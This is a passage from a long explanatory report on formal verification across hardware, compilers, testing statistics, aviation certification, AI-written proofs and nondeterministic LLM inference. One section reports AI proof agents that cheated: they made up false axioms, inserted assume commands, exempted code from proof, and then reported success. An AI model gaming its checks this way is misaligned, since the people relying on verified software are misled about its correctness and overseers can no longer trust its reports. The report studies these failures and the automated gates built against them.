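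### Verisoft and CakeML

Verisoft, a German project of the 2000s, had a much more advanced processor, the VAMP. Lööw, Kumar and colleagues note in *Verified Compilation on a Verified Processor* (2019) that it worked on several instructions at once and could execute them out of order, as fast commercial processors do. Verisoft's programming language, C0, resembled a small part of C, and its compiler did no optimisation. The project's goal was a complete computer system, including an operating system and a program for signed email.

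Verisoft's chain of proofs had gaps. The developers proved about 1,500 lines of the compiler's code generation correct, but not the parts that read the source text and handled input and output. An unproved tool translated the processor design into Verilog. The project also had no proved way to turn the compiler itself into machine code for the VAMP.

Lööw and colleagues closed this last gap for CakeML, the verified compiler from the section on compilers. They designed a simple 32-bit processor called Silver and proved that its Verilog description implements its ISA. They then ran CakeML programs on it, including a sorting program, a proof checker and the CakeML compiler. For a program that counts words, the final theorem is roughly this:

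```
if    the input is no larger than about 5 MB,
      memory holds the compiled program and the input, and
      memory and the other devices behave as the model describes
then  the processor eventually halts for good, and
      its output is the correct word count,
      or only the beginning of it if memory ran out
```

The compiler's theorem made many assumptions about the machine, such as where the program lies in memory and how system calls behave. To join it to the processor's theorem, Lööw and colleagues had to prove these assumptions for Silver. They found that the assumptions about memory addresses contradicted each other. No machine could satisfy them all, so the compiler's theorem, as stated, was true but applied to no real program. A proof checker can't detect this, because a theorem with impossible assumptions is still valid. The mistake was easy to correct, but it had appeared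 in the compiler's main published result.

The last line of the theorem allows any program to run out of memory, which led to another surprise. CakeML programs began by checking their memory layout, and if a check failed, they stopped and reported that they were out of memory. When the team first ran programs on Silver, the layout was slightly wrong and the checks failed, so the programs stopped, as the theorem allowed. The team changed the start-up code so that a failed check no longer stops the program.

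Users still have to trust the tools that turn Verilog into a circuit and the chip that runs it. The chip was an FPGA, whose circuits people can configure after manufacture. Silver also relied on a neighbouring Arm processor running Linux to load its memory and print its output. Lööw and colleagues used the Arm processor for convenience and think it would be easy to replace.

### A light switch with one theorem

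In *Integration Verification Across Software and Hardware for a Simple Embedded System*, Erbsen, Gruetter and colleagues (2021) criticise earlier stacks for using invented instruction sets, unrealistic input and output, and programs with little interaction, and they chose a more realistic setting for their own proof. Their system runs on a RISC-V processor and switches a light on and off in response to network commands. The application, device drivers, compiler and processor are all part of one mathematical object in the proof assistant Rocq.

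The program runs in an endless loop, so the theorem can't be about a final result. Instead, it is about the sequence of values that the processor exchanges with the network chip and the light switch. Every possible sequence has to be the beginning of one that fits this pattern:

```
start-up, then any number of rounds, each of which is one of:
    receive a valid packet with command b, then set the switch to b
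    receive any other packet, and leave the switch alone
    find that no packet has arrived
```

Here b is a single bit that means "on" or "off". The theorem covers all packets, including those an attacker has designed to overflow a buffer and take control of the machine. In every case, the program can only set the switch as a valid command specifies or leave it unchanged.

The theorem only requires a sequence to be the beginning of a good one, so a processor that stopped after start-up would satisfy it. It therefore guarantees that the light never changes wrongly, but not that it changes within a second, or at all. The specification also doesn't restrict who can send a packet, so anybody on the network can switch the light.

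The main difficulty was to make the models of the layers meet. RISC-V programs exchange data with devices by loading and storing at special addresses that don't belong to ordinary memory. In the proof, the model of each layer keeps a log of these loads and stores. The separate proofs then show that

logs of the circuit ⊆ logs the ISA allows ⊆ logs the source program allows ⊆ good logs

where ⊆ means that everything on the left is also on the right. The first step is the processor's proof, the second is the compiler's and the third is the program's. The compiler's proof and the processor's proof use the same formal model of RISC-V, so they can't disagree about what an instruction does. When developers replace the compiler, they only have to prove the middle step again.

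The shared model must still match the actual circuit. For example, the processor fetches instructions from a separate copy of the program, which it doesn't update when the program writes to memory. If a program changed its own machine code, the processor would keep executing the old instructions. The RISC-V standard allows this unless the program first requests an update. The shared model therefore records which addresses are still safe to execute, and the compiler's proof must show that the program never jumps to an address it has overwritten.

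People who rely on the light switch have to trust the specification, Rocq's proof checker, the network chip, and the tools that turn the processor design into an FPGA circuit. They don't have to trust the compiler, the drivers or the processor's control logic. The processor proof covers a description in Kami, a hardware language inside Rocq. That description is one step further from the circuit than the Verilog that Silver's proof covers.

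### Authenticated messages and mixed languages

*Foundational Integration Verification of a Cryptographic Server* (Erbsen, Philipoom and colleagues, 2024), a later project from the same group, addresses who sent the packet. It verifies a small server that flips one bit when it receives a message with the right public-key authentication. The specification describes the machine code, the network packets and the mathematics of the elliptic curves behind the encryption. The proof also sets a fixed limit on memory use, which would rule out a crash like Verdi's.

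The proof ends at the machine code and doesn't include a processor, but it covers harder software. Its developers wrote and proved different parts with very different tools, and their productivity varied greatly depending on the combination of tool and task. Erbsen and colleagues suggest judging such projects by how many layers they cover, how varied their tools are, and how little tool code people have to trust.

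Ordinary software often mixes languages too, as the Linux kernel now does with C and Rust. The Rust compiler rejects programs with certain memory errors, so it does some of the verification itself. *End-to-end Compositional Verification of Program Safety through Verified and Verifying Compilation* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this verifying compilation and combines it with verified compilation, as in CompCert.

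Their example is a hash map, a table that finds a value by turning its key into a position in an array. They wrote the array in C and the lists stored in it in Owlang, a small language based on Rust. The two parts call each other. The C code asks the Owlang function `hash(k, range)` for a position, and the function returns the remainder of k divided by `range`. Owlang's compiler checks for memory errors such as using memory after releasing it, but it doesn't notice that the division fails if `range` is 0. The C code is safe only if the position is smaller than the size of the array. So each part needs a promise from the other:

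```
C code promises:       range is not 0
Owlang code promises:  the result is smaller than range
```

Wu and colleagues define safety so that people can prove each part safe separately under such promises, compile the parts with different verified compilers, and join the results. They prove that the combined assembly code never performs an undefined operation. This is weaker than proving that the table always returns the right value, and the proof doesn't extend to a processor. Owlang also has no references, which Rust programs use constantly. But the method works without changing the existing proofs of the C compiler, so it may be easier to extend to real projects than a proof designed as one piece.

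### Comparison with a phone or a server

All of these systems are tiny compared with everyday software. A phone's operating system alone has tens of millions of lines of code.

| System | Processor | Programs running |
|---|---|---|
| Computational Logic's Nim player | One simple core | One |
| CakeML on Silver | One core, one instruction at a time | One, without an operating system |
| MIT's light switch | One core with a short pipeline | One, without an operating system |
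| Modern phone | Several cores that guess ahead and reorder instructions, plus graphics processors | Hundreds |

According to Fonseca and colleagues, the verified systems they studied have 20,000 to 54,000 lines of code, while Cassandra, a widely used database, has 374,000. The verified prototypes also mostly lack data storage and management tools, which contained about 70% of the 555 bugs the researchers examined in ordinary systems. A proof that covers only the protocol would have prevented few of these bugs.

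The verified systems also avoid concurrency, in which several activities share the same memory. Two activities of ten steps each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and a proof has to cover all of them. None of the three verified distributed systems uses concurrency within a server. Only 24 of the 555 bugs came from concurrency, but Fonseca and colleagues note that people often fail to report such bugs. Phones and servers need concurrency, because without it they would leave all but one of their cores idle.

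Silver takes about four hours to compile a one-line program that a modern Intel processor compiles in two or three seconds, which makes it roughly 5,000 to 7,000 times slower. It accepts at most 5 MB of input, about the size of one phone photo. Silver is slow because its designers kept it simple to make the proof easier, and because it runs on an FPGA, which is slower than an ordinary chip. The proof itself doesn't slow it down. Processors that reorder instructions can also be verified, as Verisoft did with VAMP, though this takes more work.

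### Checking a claim that a system is "fully verified"

The phrase can describe anything from one function to a whole computer. Someone who has to judge such a claim can ask five questions.

1. **Which property did somebody prove?** A system can be safe without giving right answers, and can give right answers without ever being on time. A draft European standard for operating systems lists proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality as three separate measures, according to June Andronick's abstract for the seL4 Summit (2026). A supplier should be able to name the property and show the theorem.

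2. **Which version and configuration does the proof cover?** The product may have more processor cores than the proof allows, or features that developers added later. Buyers should ask whether the supplier checked the proof again for the exact version on sale.

3. **Which layers does the proof include, and does one theorem join them?** If there are separate proofs, somebody has to compare their models of each interface. This is especially hard if the proofs use different logics, as those of seL4 and CompCert do.

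4. **What are the assumptions, and can they all be true at once?** The best evidence is a proof that some actual design satisfies them, like the one that exposed the contradiction in CakeML's theorem. The buyer's own machine has to satisfy them too.

5. **What did testing find outside the proof?** Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that duplicates and reorders network packets, interrupts disk writes and causes system errors. It also gives the verifier tasks that ought to fail, and disables pieces of the program to see whether the proof still succeeds. The toolkit detects 13 of their 16 bugs. A supplier who has run no such tests has no evidence about the parts where all 16 were found.

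## How far ordinary software development is from these guarantees

Most software comes with no proof about any of its layers. Teams rely on code review, tests, fuzzing, safer programming languages and updates after release. These methods find many bugs, but they rarely show that none are left.

### What the usual methods can show

In a code review, a colleague reads a change before it goes into the product. A reviewer who knows about overflow may spot the bug in the averaging function's `(a + b) / 2` at once, but the same bug stayed in Java's standard library for about nine years.

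A test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the result with the right answer. The averaging function passes every test with small numbers. A programmer who didn't think of overflow when writing the code probably won't think of it when choosing tests.

A fuzzer automatically generates huge numbers of inputs and usually looks for crashes. The averaging function never crashes, so a simple fuzzer would find nothing wrong. If the programmer tells the compiler to stop the program whenever a sum overflows, random inputs expose the bug almost immediately, because about a quarter of all pairs overflow. But if the fuzzer can only reach the function through a binary search, it must generate a list of a billion entries to trigger the overflow. Even so, by May 2025 Google's OSS-Fuzz, a free fuzzing service for open-source projects, had helped developers find and fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities,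 which are bugs that an attacker can exploit.

Memory-safe languages such as Rust give a guarantee for every input. Outside code marked `unsafe`, a Rust program can't read past the end of an array or use memory it has already released. Google reported in November 2025 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20%, as its developers wrote more new code in memory-safe languages. But a Rust version of the averaging function, built with default release settings, can return a negative average for two positive numbers, because overflow isn't a memory error.

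Companies fix many of the remaining bugs after users or attackers find them. This can take a long time, and the fixes can cause new failures. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) mentions a vulnerability in the command-line program Bash that nobody discovered for 25 years, and an update from the security company CrowdStrike that disrupted 8.5 million devices in 2024. According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, the update made its software try to read a 21st value from a list of 20. The company had tested this kind of update, but only with a setting that ignored the 21st value.

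### How many defects remain

Heiser's rule of thumb is one to three bugs per thousand lines of code, so an operating system with 30 million lines would have 30,000 to 90,000 bugs. Heiser allows for some improvement in code quality since the rule originated, and claims only that mainstream systems have thousands of faults. Linux has about ten critical exploits a year in MITRE's vulnerability list.

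Bug trackers give another rough measure. *LLVM-Bench* (Tian, Zhao et al., 2026) reports that users and developers of the compiler system LLVM have filed nearly 100,000 issues, of which about 30,000 are still open. Some are feature requests, but in a sample of 423 resolved issues, three quarters were bugs. Half the sampled issues took six days or less to resolve, but a few took years, so the average was 72 days.

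The public CVE list, which numbers known vulnerabilities, grew by about 40,000 entries in 2024 and about 48,000 in 2025. These counts depend partly on how many people look for vulnerabilities and how they report them, so the 20% rise doesn't show that software got 20% worse. For example, the Linux kernel's developers began assigning their own CVE numbers in 2024 and now give one to almost any bug fix that might affect security.

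### The arithmetic of testing

Systems that people's lives depend on need far lower failure rates. The usual target for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that this isn't excessive. If one system on each of 1,000 aircraft just meets the target, the chance of at least one such failure in 30 years is about 10%, and an aircraft has many critical systems. The target formally leaves out software faults, but Littlewood and Strigini see no good reason to exempt software when engineers must give numbers for everything else.

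Suppose a program fails λ times per hour on average. If λ stays constant, the probability that the program runs for t hours without failing is

e^(−λt)

A billion hours is about 114,000 years. But a program that fails once in a billion hours on average still has a probability of e⁻¹, or 37%, of getting through a test of that length. To be 95% confident that the true rate is lower, we need a test that such a program would pass only 5% of the time:

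e^(−λt) = 0.05, so t = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

For a failure rate of one in a billion hours, the test lasts about 342,000 years. The table gives the test length for several rates, with no failures allowed.

| Failure rate to rule out | On one machine | On 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 125 days | 3 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 hours | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 in a million hours | 342 years | 125 days |
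| 1 in a billion hours | 342,000 years | 342 years |

Engineers rarely have 1,000 copies of a flight control system to test. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli think engineers can afford about ten at most. They calculate that if a system just met a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, ten copies would run for 114,155 years on average before the first failure.

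Littlewood and Strigini ask how much confidence an observer should have after seeing a program run without failure for t₀ hours. For an observer with no earlier opinion about the program, they derive the probability that it runs for another t hours:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for some time without failing has a 50% chance of running for as long again without failing. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another billion hours without one is about one in a million.

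Testers usually fix the bugs they find, so the program improves during the test. But the bugs that cause the most failures tend to appear first, and the rest take longer and longer to find. Using data from a military-style command and control system, Littlewood and Strigini estimate how long the program would run, on average, after each repair before failing again. The total testing time was 22 times this estimate by the 40th failure and about 70 times by the 130th. In another study they cite, about a third of the faults in some large systems each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

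Butler and Finelli fitted a curve to the first six bugs that researchers removed from an experimental program. According to the curve, the researchers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. This estimate assumes that every repair works, but a repair can introduce a new bug, so the hours of testing before the repair count for less.

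A good record on earlier projects doesn't help much either. If a team has used the same method on n similar projects and all succeeded, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability of success on the next one at (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 92% after ten successes.

Statistical testing can work for systems that rarely have to act. A nuclear reactor's protection system might have to shut the reactor down only once every few years. To show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 10,000 such emergencies, engineers need about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a failure, which is feasible. The simulations have to resemble real emergencies and include each kind about as often as it occurs in practice. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that engineers should calculate failure rates because otherwise they may miss chances to reduce risk,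 but accepts that this won't be practical for every system.

These calculations show how much reliability testers can demonstrate, but the software may be much more reliable than that. In a few years on one machine, testers could rule out failure rates down to roughly one in 10,000 hours. If each aircraft had 100 critical systems, and each system caused a fatal accident at that rate, there would be 500,000 fatal accidents in the 50 million hours flown worldwide each year, but the actual number is usually below 20.

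### How aviation software gets approved

Aviation authorities therefore judge software by how it was developed rather than by a measured failure rate. The main standard, DO-178C, sorts software into five levels according to the worst effect a failure could have. At level A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, the developers have to meet 71 objectives. They must trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and trace all the code back to a requirement. People who didn't write the code must do many of the checks.

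The developers also have to show that their tests exercise the code thoroughly. Suppose a program raises the spoilers, the panels that help an aircraft slow down on landing, when `on_ground and lever_pulled` is true. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough here: one with both conditions true, one with only `on_ground` true, and one with only `lever_pulled` true. A decision with n conditions needs at least n + 1 tests, whereas testing every combination would take 2ⁿ.

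The averaging function contains no decisions, so a single test with the numbers 2 and 4 achieves 100% coverage, even by this standard, without exposing the overflow. DO-178C also requires tests with extreme and invalid inputs, which would probably expose it.

The standard doesn't explain how to turn all this evidence into a failure rate. It leaves out methods that predict reliability from measurements of the development process because, according to a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, they "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed".

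Airliners' low accident rates suggest that the process works well, although pilots and backup systems also prevent accidents when software goes wrong. It works less well when the requirements are wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, and a control program repeatedly pushed the nose down. The program met its requirements, but they allowed it to act on a single sensor.

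DO-178C has a supplement that lets developers replace some tests with proofs. Airbus had already used proofs in place of some unit tests for the A380's software. But developers can get software approved without proving anything about it.

### Where companies use proof every day

Cryptographic libraries are probably the most common place to find verified code. Many programs rely on them, published standards define what most of their functions must return, and a small mistake can reveal a secret key. One kind of cryptographic function, the hash function, turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. In April 2025 Jonathan Protzenko, a developer of the verified library HACL*, reported that Python had replaced its built-in versions of the standard hash functions with 15,000 lines of HACL* code. Python users get the verified code automatically, without needing to know anything about proofs.

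The messaging app Signal uses curve25519-dalek, a library for calculations on elliptic curves. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (Sun, Fong and colleagues, 2026) reports that three people spent five months verifying the library.

Amazon's cloud service uses automatic proof to check who can access customers' data. A customer writes rules such as "people in the accounts department may read this folder, unless they connect from outside the office". With dozens of rules, it's hard to see whether some unexpected combination lets a stranger in. Amazon's tool turns the rules into a logical formula and uses a solver to check whether any request from outside the company would succeed. If the solver finds one, the customer can look at it. If it proves that none exists, the proof covers every possible outside request, although the rules may still give the wrong employees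 access. In 2022 Amazon reported that it was running a billion such queries a day.

For Cedar, a newer language for access rules, Amazon's developers proved properties of a simplified model of the program that evaluates the rules. They also run the model and the real program on millions of random inputs and compare the answers. This takes less work than verifying the real program, but it relies on testing, rather than proof, to show that the program matches the model. In 2025, Marc Brooker and Ankush Desai of Amazon described this and several other uses of formal methods at the company.

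Heiser lists drones, military systems and aircraft communications among the uses of seL4 outside data centres. In 2021, the US defence research agency DARPA invited people at the hacking conference DEF CON to break into a drone that ran on seL4, and nobody succeeded.

In 1993 Littlewood and Strigini thought proofs might one day give nearly complete assurance for small, well-understood problems, but considered the set of such problems "now empty". Today a few kinds of problem, including hash functions, arguably qualify. Their specifications are precise and rarely change, and the same code has so many users that the effort of proving it correct is tiny per user.

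### Why most teams don't use proof

The blog post *Why software has bugs* argues that people know how to write correct software, but removing every bug costs more than it is worth for most applications. A typo in a game annoys some players, and the studio can fix it next week. Companies that make products where correctness matters more, such as processors and cars, spend more on it and achieve it.

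The examples are a bit too favourable. Processors have long lists of known design errors (see the section on processors), and carmakers regularly recall vehicles to repair software. But companies spend more on proof where errors are expensive, as Intel did after the Pentium division bug. A proof as costly as seL4's would make no sense for a program that one company uses for two years.

Even if bugs are an economic choice, that choice may be bad for society. Companies that save money on checking often don't pay for the harm their bugs cause. When CrowdStrike's update failed, airlines cancelled flights for passengers who weren't CrowdStrike's customers. Most buyers also can't tell a carefully checked program from a careless one, so they have little reason to pay extra. New EU liability rules, due to apply to products sold after 9 December 2026, count software as a product, which should make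 companies pay for more of this harm.

Proofs can save money too. Amazon's engineers used a proof to check hand-optimised machine code for RSA, a widely used method of signing data. The new code produced 33% to 94% more signatures per second on one of Amazon's processors, depending on key length. Without the proof, they might not have risked using such complicated code.

Ordinary software is also hard to verify for reasons other than cost. A shop's website may change every day, and each change to the code may require a change to the proof. Its SQL or JavaScript may have no verified compiler. More importantly, nobody has written down precisely what the website should do. The owners know it should show relevant products, but they couldn't state this as a postcondition. They could still specify some parts of its behavior, such as "never charge a customer twice for one order".

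Few people have the necessary skills. According to Heiser, most successful seL4 products came from companies that worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates from their university. Better building blocks can help. A second-year student wrote a network driver for LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4, in 569 lines, while the Linux driver for the same device has 4,775. The LionsOS developers have begun to verify components of this size with automatic tools.

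### More code and more known flaws

AI systems now write a lot of software. According to Bursuc and colleagues, Google said in early 2025 that it created over 30% of its software with AI. In 2026 the developers of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, used AI to port it from the language Zig to Rust. The Rust compiler can rule out many memory errors in the new program, but it can't check that the program behaves like the old one, so the developers have to rely on tests for that.

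Tests can miss many errors in AI-written code. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) took 500 real problems from open-source Python projects and produced a formal specification for each correct solution. They then tested Claude Opus 4.8 on the problems. About a quarter of its solutions that passed all the hidden tests were still wrong for some permitted input. The study had no comparison group of human programmers, so code written by people may have similar flaws. But a team that accepts ten times as much code because it passes the tests will also accept more of these mistakes.

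AI also finds flaws in software that people have used for decades. In January 2026 the developers of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, published fixes for 12 vulnerabilities, all found by the AI security company AISLE. Some had been in the code for more than 20 years, although fuzzers and human experts had examined it many times.

Such discoveries make software safer if developers fix the flaws before attackers use them. AI is less helpful for fixing flaws in very large projects. The AI models and agents that Tian and colleagues tested resolved at most 22% of the 423 LLVM issues, even with the results of several combined. The best systems resolve about 95% of the issues in a popular benchmark of smaller projects. Tian's study didn't include the strongest models of 2026, so the gap is probably smaller now.

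### Proofs written by AI

AI can also write proofs, which removes much of the work. A proof checker checks an AI's proof the same way as any other, so nobody has to trust the AI. Bursuc and colleagues use "vericoding" to mean asking a model to write both a program and a proof that the program meets a given formal specification. Their 2025 benchmark contains 12,504 specifications, mostly for single functions, written in Dafny, Lean or Verus (a verifier for Rust). For most tasks, they gave each of nine models five attempts and told it about any errors after each one.

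| Language | Best single model | At least one of the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 27% |

The tasks differ somewhat between languages, but other factors help explain the large differences in results. Dafny's numbers can be any size by default, and its solver finds many proofs without help. In Verus, the model also has to prove that 32-bit or 64-bit calculations don't overflow. In Lean, the model has to write most of the proof itself, and Bursuc and colleagues suspect that models were trained more on mathematics than on programs. Plain-language descriptions of the tasks didn't improve the results.

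Bursuc and colleagues also report that success on an older Dafny benchmark, where the program already exists and only the proof is missing, rose from 68% to 96% in just over a year. This slightly overstates the progress, because the 68% is for one model and the 96% combines the results of several. The best single model reached 89%.

These models are now more than a year old, and newer benchmarks use whole projects. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) collects 43 projects with 2,705 specifications in Lean. An agent has to write all the modules of a project and prove that they meet every specification, and a change to one module can break the proofs of another. The best agent completed 27 of the 43 projects. On ten projects, every agent failed, even when it received a working program and only had to prove it correct. The agents tended to work on each specification separately instead of building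 up the shared intermediate results that the proofs needed.

Experts who guide the AI can get much further. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) verified xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for students whose kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. AI agents wrote most of the proof, which has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for every line of code. The work took 102 days, including developing the proof framework. The researchers designed the overall plan and wrote instructions about three times as long as their paper.

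The theorem covers several things that seL4's proofs leave out or assume, such as multiple processor cores and the boot code. It applies to the bytes of the compiled kernel, so it doesn't depend on the compiler. For example, if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a few listed error messages. The proof covers every order in which eight cores might access memory, and a power failure at any moment. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found 11 bugs in xv6 during this work, and one in the official formal model of RISC-V.

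The theorem doesn't guarantee that the system will print anything, or that one program's secrets can't leak to another. It also assumes that processors don't reorder writes to memory, although the RISC-V standard allows this. But the proof shows that experts using AI can now verify a kernel of about seL4's original size in months instead of years, even if nobody designed it with a proof in mind.

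Sun and colleagues used AI to write a new proof for curve25519-dalek, the library in Signal. The agent took 11.4 hours and cost $467, while the earlier proof took three people five months. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the agent received the specifications of the library's public functions and a collection of mathematical facts. It still had to work out all the intermediate specifications and proofs. The system also verified a previously unverified library for the encryption method ChaCha20.

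### When the AI cheats or the specification is weak

An earlier version of the same system reported that it had proved 97.1% of curve25519-dalek. When the researchers checked, they found that 11 of the proofs relied on axioms (statements the checker accepts without proof) that the agent had made up. All but one of these axioms were false for some inputs. Another five proofs had broken other parts of the library.

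The agent's instructions had forbidden both, but no program enforced the instructions. Sun and colleagues conclude that "rules without gates are only suggestions". Their current system automatically rejects new axioms, changes to the given specifications, and attempts to copy the old proof from the project's history. In a fresh session, the same model proved corrected versions of all 11 statements for $45, so it had cheated on work it was able to do.

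*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes similar behaviour by agents writing encryption and network software at the German security company secunet. They used SPARK, a language with an automatic verifier. When one agent couldn't prove some conditions, it inserted commands that made the verifier assume them, then reported success. After Philipp forbade this, an agent marked parts of the code as exempt from proof. An automated check can't reject all such exemptions, because some code, such as the part that interacts with the operating system, needs them.

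The finished software has about 78,000 lines, and the verifier proved 49,280 separate conditions about it. It still contained mistakes. For one of them, SSH, a standard for secure remote access, defines how two computers calculate their encryption keys. They hash several values, including a shared secret K, a fingerprint H of the messages so far, and a letter X that distinguishes the keys:

```
standard:      hash(K, H, X, session number)
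agent's code:  hash(K, X, H, session number)
```

Every proof succeeded despite the mistake, because the agent had proved only that this part of the program never crashes or reads outside its memory. The two computers also seemed to connect, since that step doesn't use these keys. The mistake appeared only when the program exchanged its first encrypted message with OpenSSH, which other people had written. In another case, an encoding function was right for the smallest key size but wrong for larger ones, and only the official test data for those sizes revealed the error.

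Philipp estimates that the agents reduced the human work by a factor of 20 to 40. The estimate comes from a single comparison of six hours of supervision with about six weeks of work by a junior developer. For most of the software, the proofs show only that it won't crash, which is much easier to prove than that it gives the right answers.

Models can also satisfy a weak specification without cheating. Bursuc and colleagues found that, in a sample of successful solutions, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. Some allowed trivial programs, and the models wrote them. The sorting function that always returns an empty list has the same problem. A person might have noticed that such programs were useless, but the models were given only the specification.

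AI makes guarantees easier to obtain mainly for software that already has a good specification. In the study of 500 Python problems, giving the model a correct formal specification raised its success rate from 85% to 95%. When the model had to write its own specification first, it did no better than without one, and only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed Ma and colleagues' checks.

Faulty specifications usually covered only part of the required behaviour. One of the problems involved a plotting program that cut off part of a chart. The correct specification requires the chart's frame to contain every point and each side of the frame to touch at least one. If the specification included only the first requirement, a program could draw a frame that was much too large and still be proved to meet it.

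## When the program is a trained AI model

In 2023 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a C program of about 700 lines that runs Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. The program is less than a tenth as long as the seL4 kernel and much simpler, so a team using similar methods could probably prove it correct. But to run even the smallest model that Meta released, the program also needs a file of about 7 billion numbers, called weights. Most of what people want to know about the model's behaviour depends on these numbers.

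### What a proof about the code would show

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In outline, the program that runs it looks like this:

```python
def next_token(text, weights):
    x = look_up(text, weights)            # turn each token into a list of numbers
    for layer in weights.layers:
        x = layer_arithmetic(x, layer)    # mostly multiplying and adding
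    scores = final_scores(x, weights)     # one score for every possible token
    return token_with_highest_score(scores)
```

To write an answer, a computer runs this function repeatedly, adding each new token to the text. Most chatbots choose at random among the more likely tokens, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the setting used here, they always take the token with the highest score.

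A specification for this function could be:

```
for all weights W and all texts t:
    next_token(t, W) is the token that the model's formula
    scores highest, given t and W
```

The theorem would hold for all weights, including random numbers, which produce gibberish, and weights that somebody has trained to put security holes into code. With a verified compiler and a verified processor, we would know that the machine had evaluated the formula correctly, but not whether the answers were good, because that depends on the particular weights.

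A training program, rather than a person, sets those weights. It starts with random numbers and adjusts them repeatedly, first to predict a huge amount of text and later to produce answers that people or other programs rate highly. Programmers can supply invariants for a proof about ordinary code because they know what each variable is for. Nobody knows what most of the numbers inside a large language model are for, and nobody has fully specified what counts as a good answer, which a proof would require.

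### Adding the same numbers in a different order

Even the weaker guarantee, that the machine evaluates the formula correctly, is missing today. The formula is about real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep only a fixed number of digits. The order of additions can therefore change the result:

(10²⁰ − 10²⁰) + 1 = 1

10²⁰ + (−10²⁰ + 1) = 0

Near 10²⁰, neighbouring numbers in the standard 64-bit format are 16,384 apart, so −10²⁰ + 1 rounds to −10²⁰ and the 1 is lost. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives a less extreme example. Its program adds 1, 0.01, 0.00001, 0.0000000001 and their negatives in 10,000 random orders. The true sum is always zero, but the program gets 102 different results, all extremely close to zero.

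Each addition in these examples rounds exactly as the floating-point standard requires. So a specification for a language model must either fix the order of every addition or allow a range of results.

### Why the same prompt can give different answers

At temperature 0 nothing is random, so the same prompt should always produce the same answer. In practice it often doesn't, because a server handles many users' requests together in a batch. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, describe what happens when a graphics processor (GPU) has to add four numbers for one request. If the batch is small, the GPU splits the sum between two of its cores to keep both busy. If the batch is large, each core adds up a whole request by itself. With a = 10²⁰, b = 1, c = −10²⁰ and d = 1, this gives:

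```
small batch:  (a + b) + (c + d)  =  10^20 + (-10^20)       =  0
large batch:  ((a + b) + c) + d  =  (10^20 - 10^20) + 1    =  1
```

The true sum is 2. In a real model, the two results usually differ only in their last digits. That difference can change which token is chosen when two tokens have almost the same score, and every later token depends on the ones before it.

Thinking Machines Lab asked a model with 235 billion weights to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, ending with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

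According to Thinking Machines Lab, the operations used to run a language model don't depend on which GPU core finishes first, though many people blame that unpredictable order for the model's varying answers. The lab's engineers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got exactly the same result each time. Whether the server is deterministic depends on what counts as its input, as with the timing of the keystrokes on the Therac-25. It is deterministic if the input includes all the requests in a batch. But each user sees only their own request, and the number of other requests changes from moment to moment, so the server can seem nondeterministic to them.

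### What repeatable answers cost

Thinking Machines Lab fixed the problem by rewriting the GPU operations to add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. On a smaller model, a job that had taken 26 seconds took 55 with the new operations, or 42 after some improvement. In the same month, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported that deterministic mode slowed SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, by an average of 34%. It recommended the mode mainly for debugging and for experiments that others need to repeat.

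One user who needs a repeatable answer can slow down everybody else in the batch. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured a server handling 11 requests. It normally produced 931 tokens a second, but only 415 when one request needed a repeatable answer. Their own system generates tokens the fast way, then recalculates them in groups of a fixed size. If a token differs, it goes back to that point and continues from there. For more than half of the requests, it never had to go back.

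Zhao and colleagues use the fact that most GPU operations give a request the same result wherever it sits in a batch, as long as the batch size stays the same. Their system processes each prompt alone, then adds dummy requests to keep the batch at a fixed size while it generates the answer. One step took 32.6 milliseconds, compared with 88.4 for fixed-order operations and 19.4 for ordinary ones.

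They prove, one token at a time, that other users' requests can't affect an answer. The proof assumes that the GPU operations behave as described and that the hardware, the software and the way the model is divided among GPUs stay the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* finds that changing the number or version of the GPUs can change the answers too. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps, so an early rounding difference can change the conclusion.

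Repeatable answers make a mistake much easier to investigate because engineers can reproduce it, but a model can also repeat the same wrong answer 1,000 times.

### The compiler fault that affected Claude

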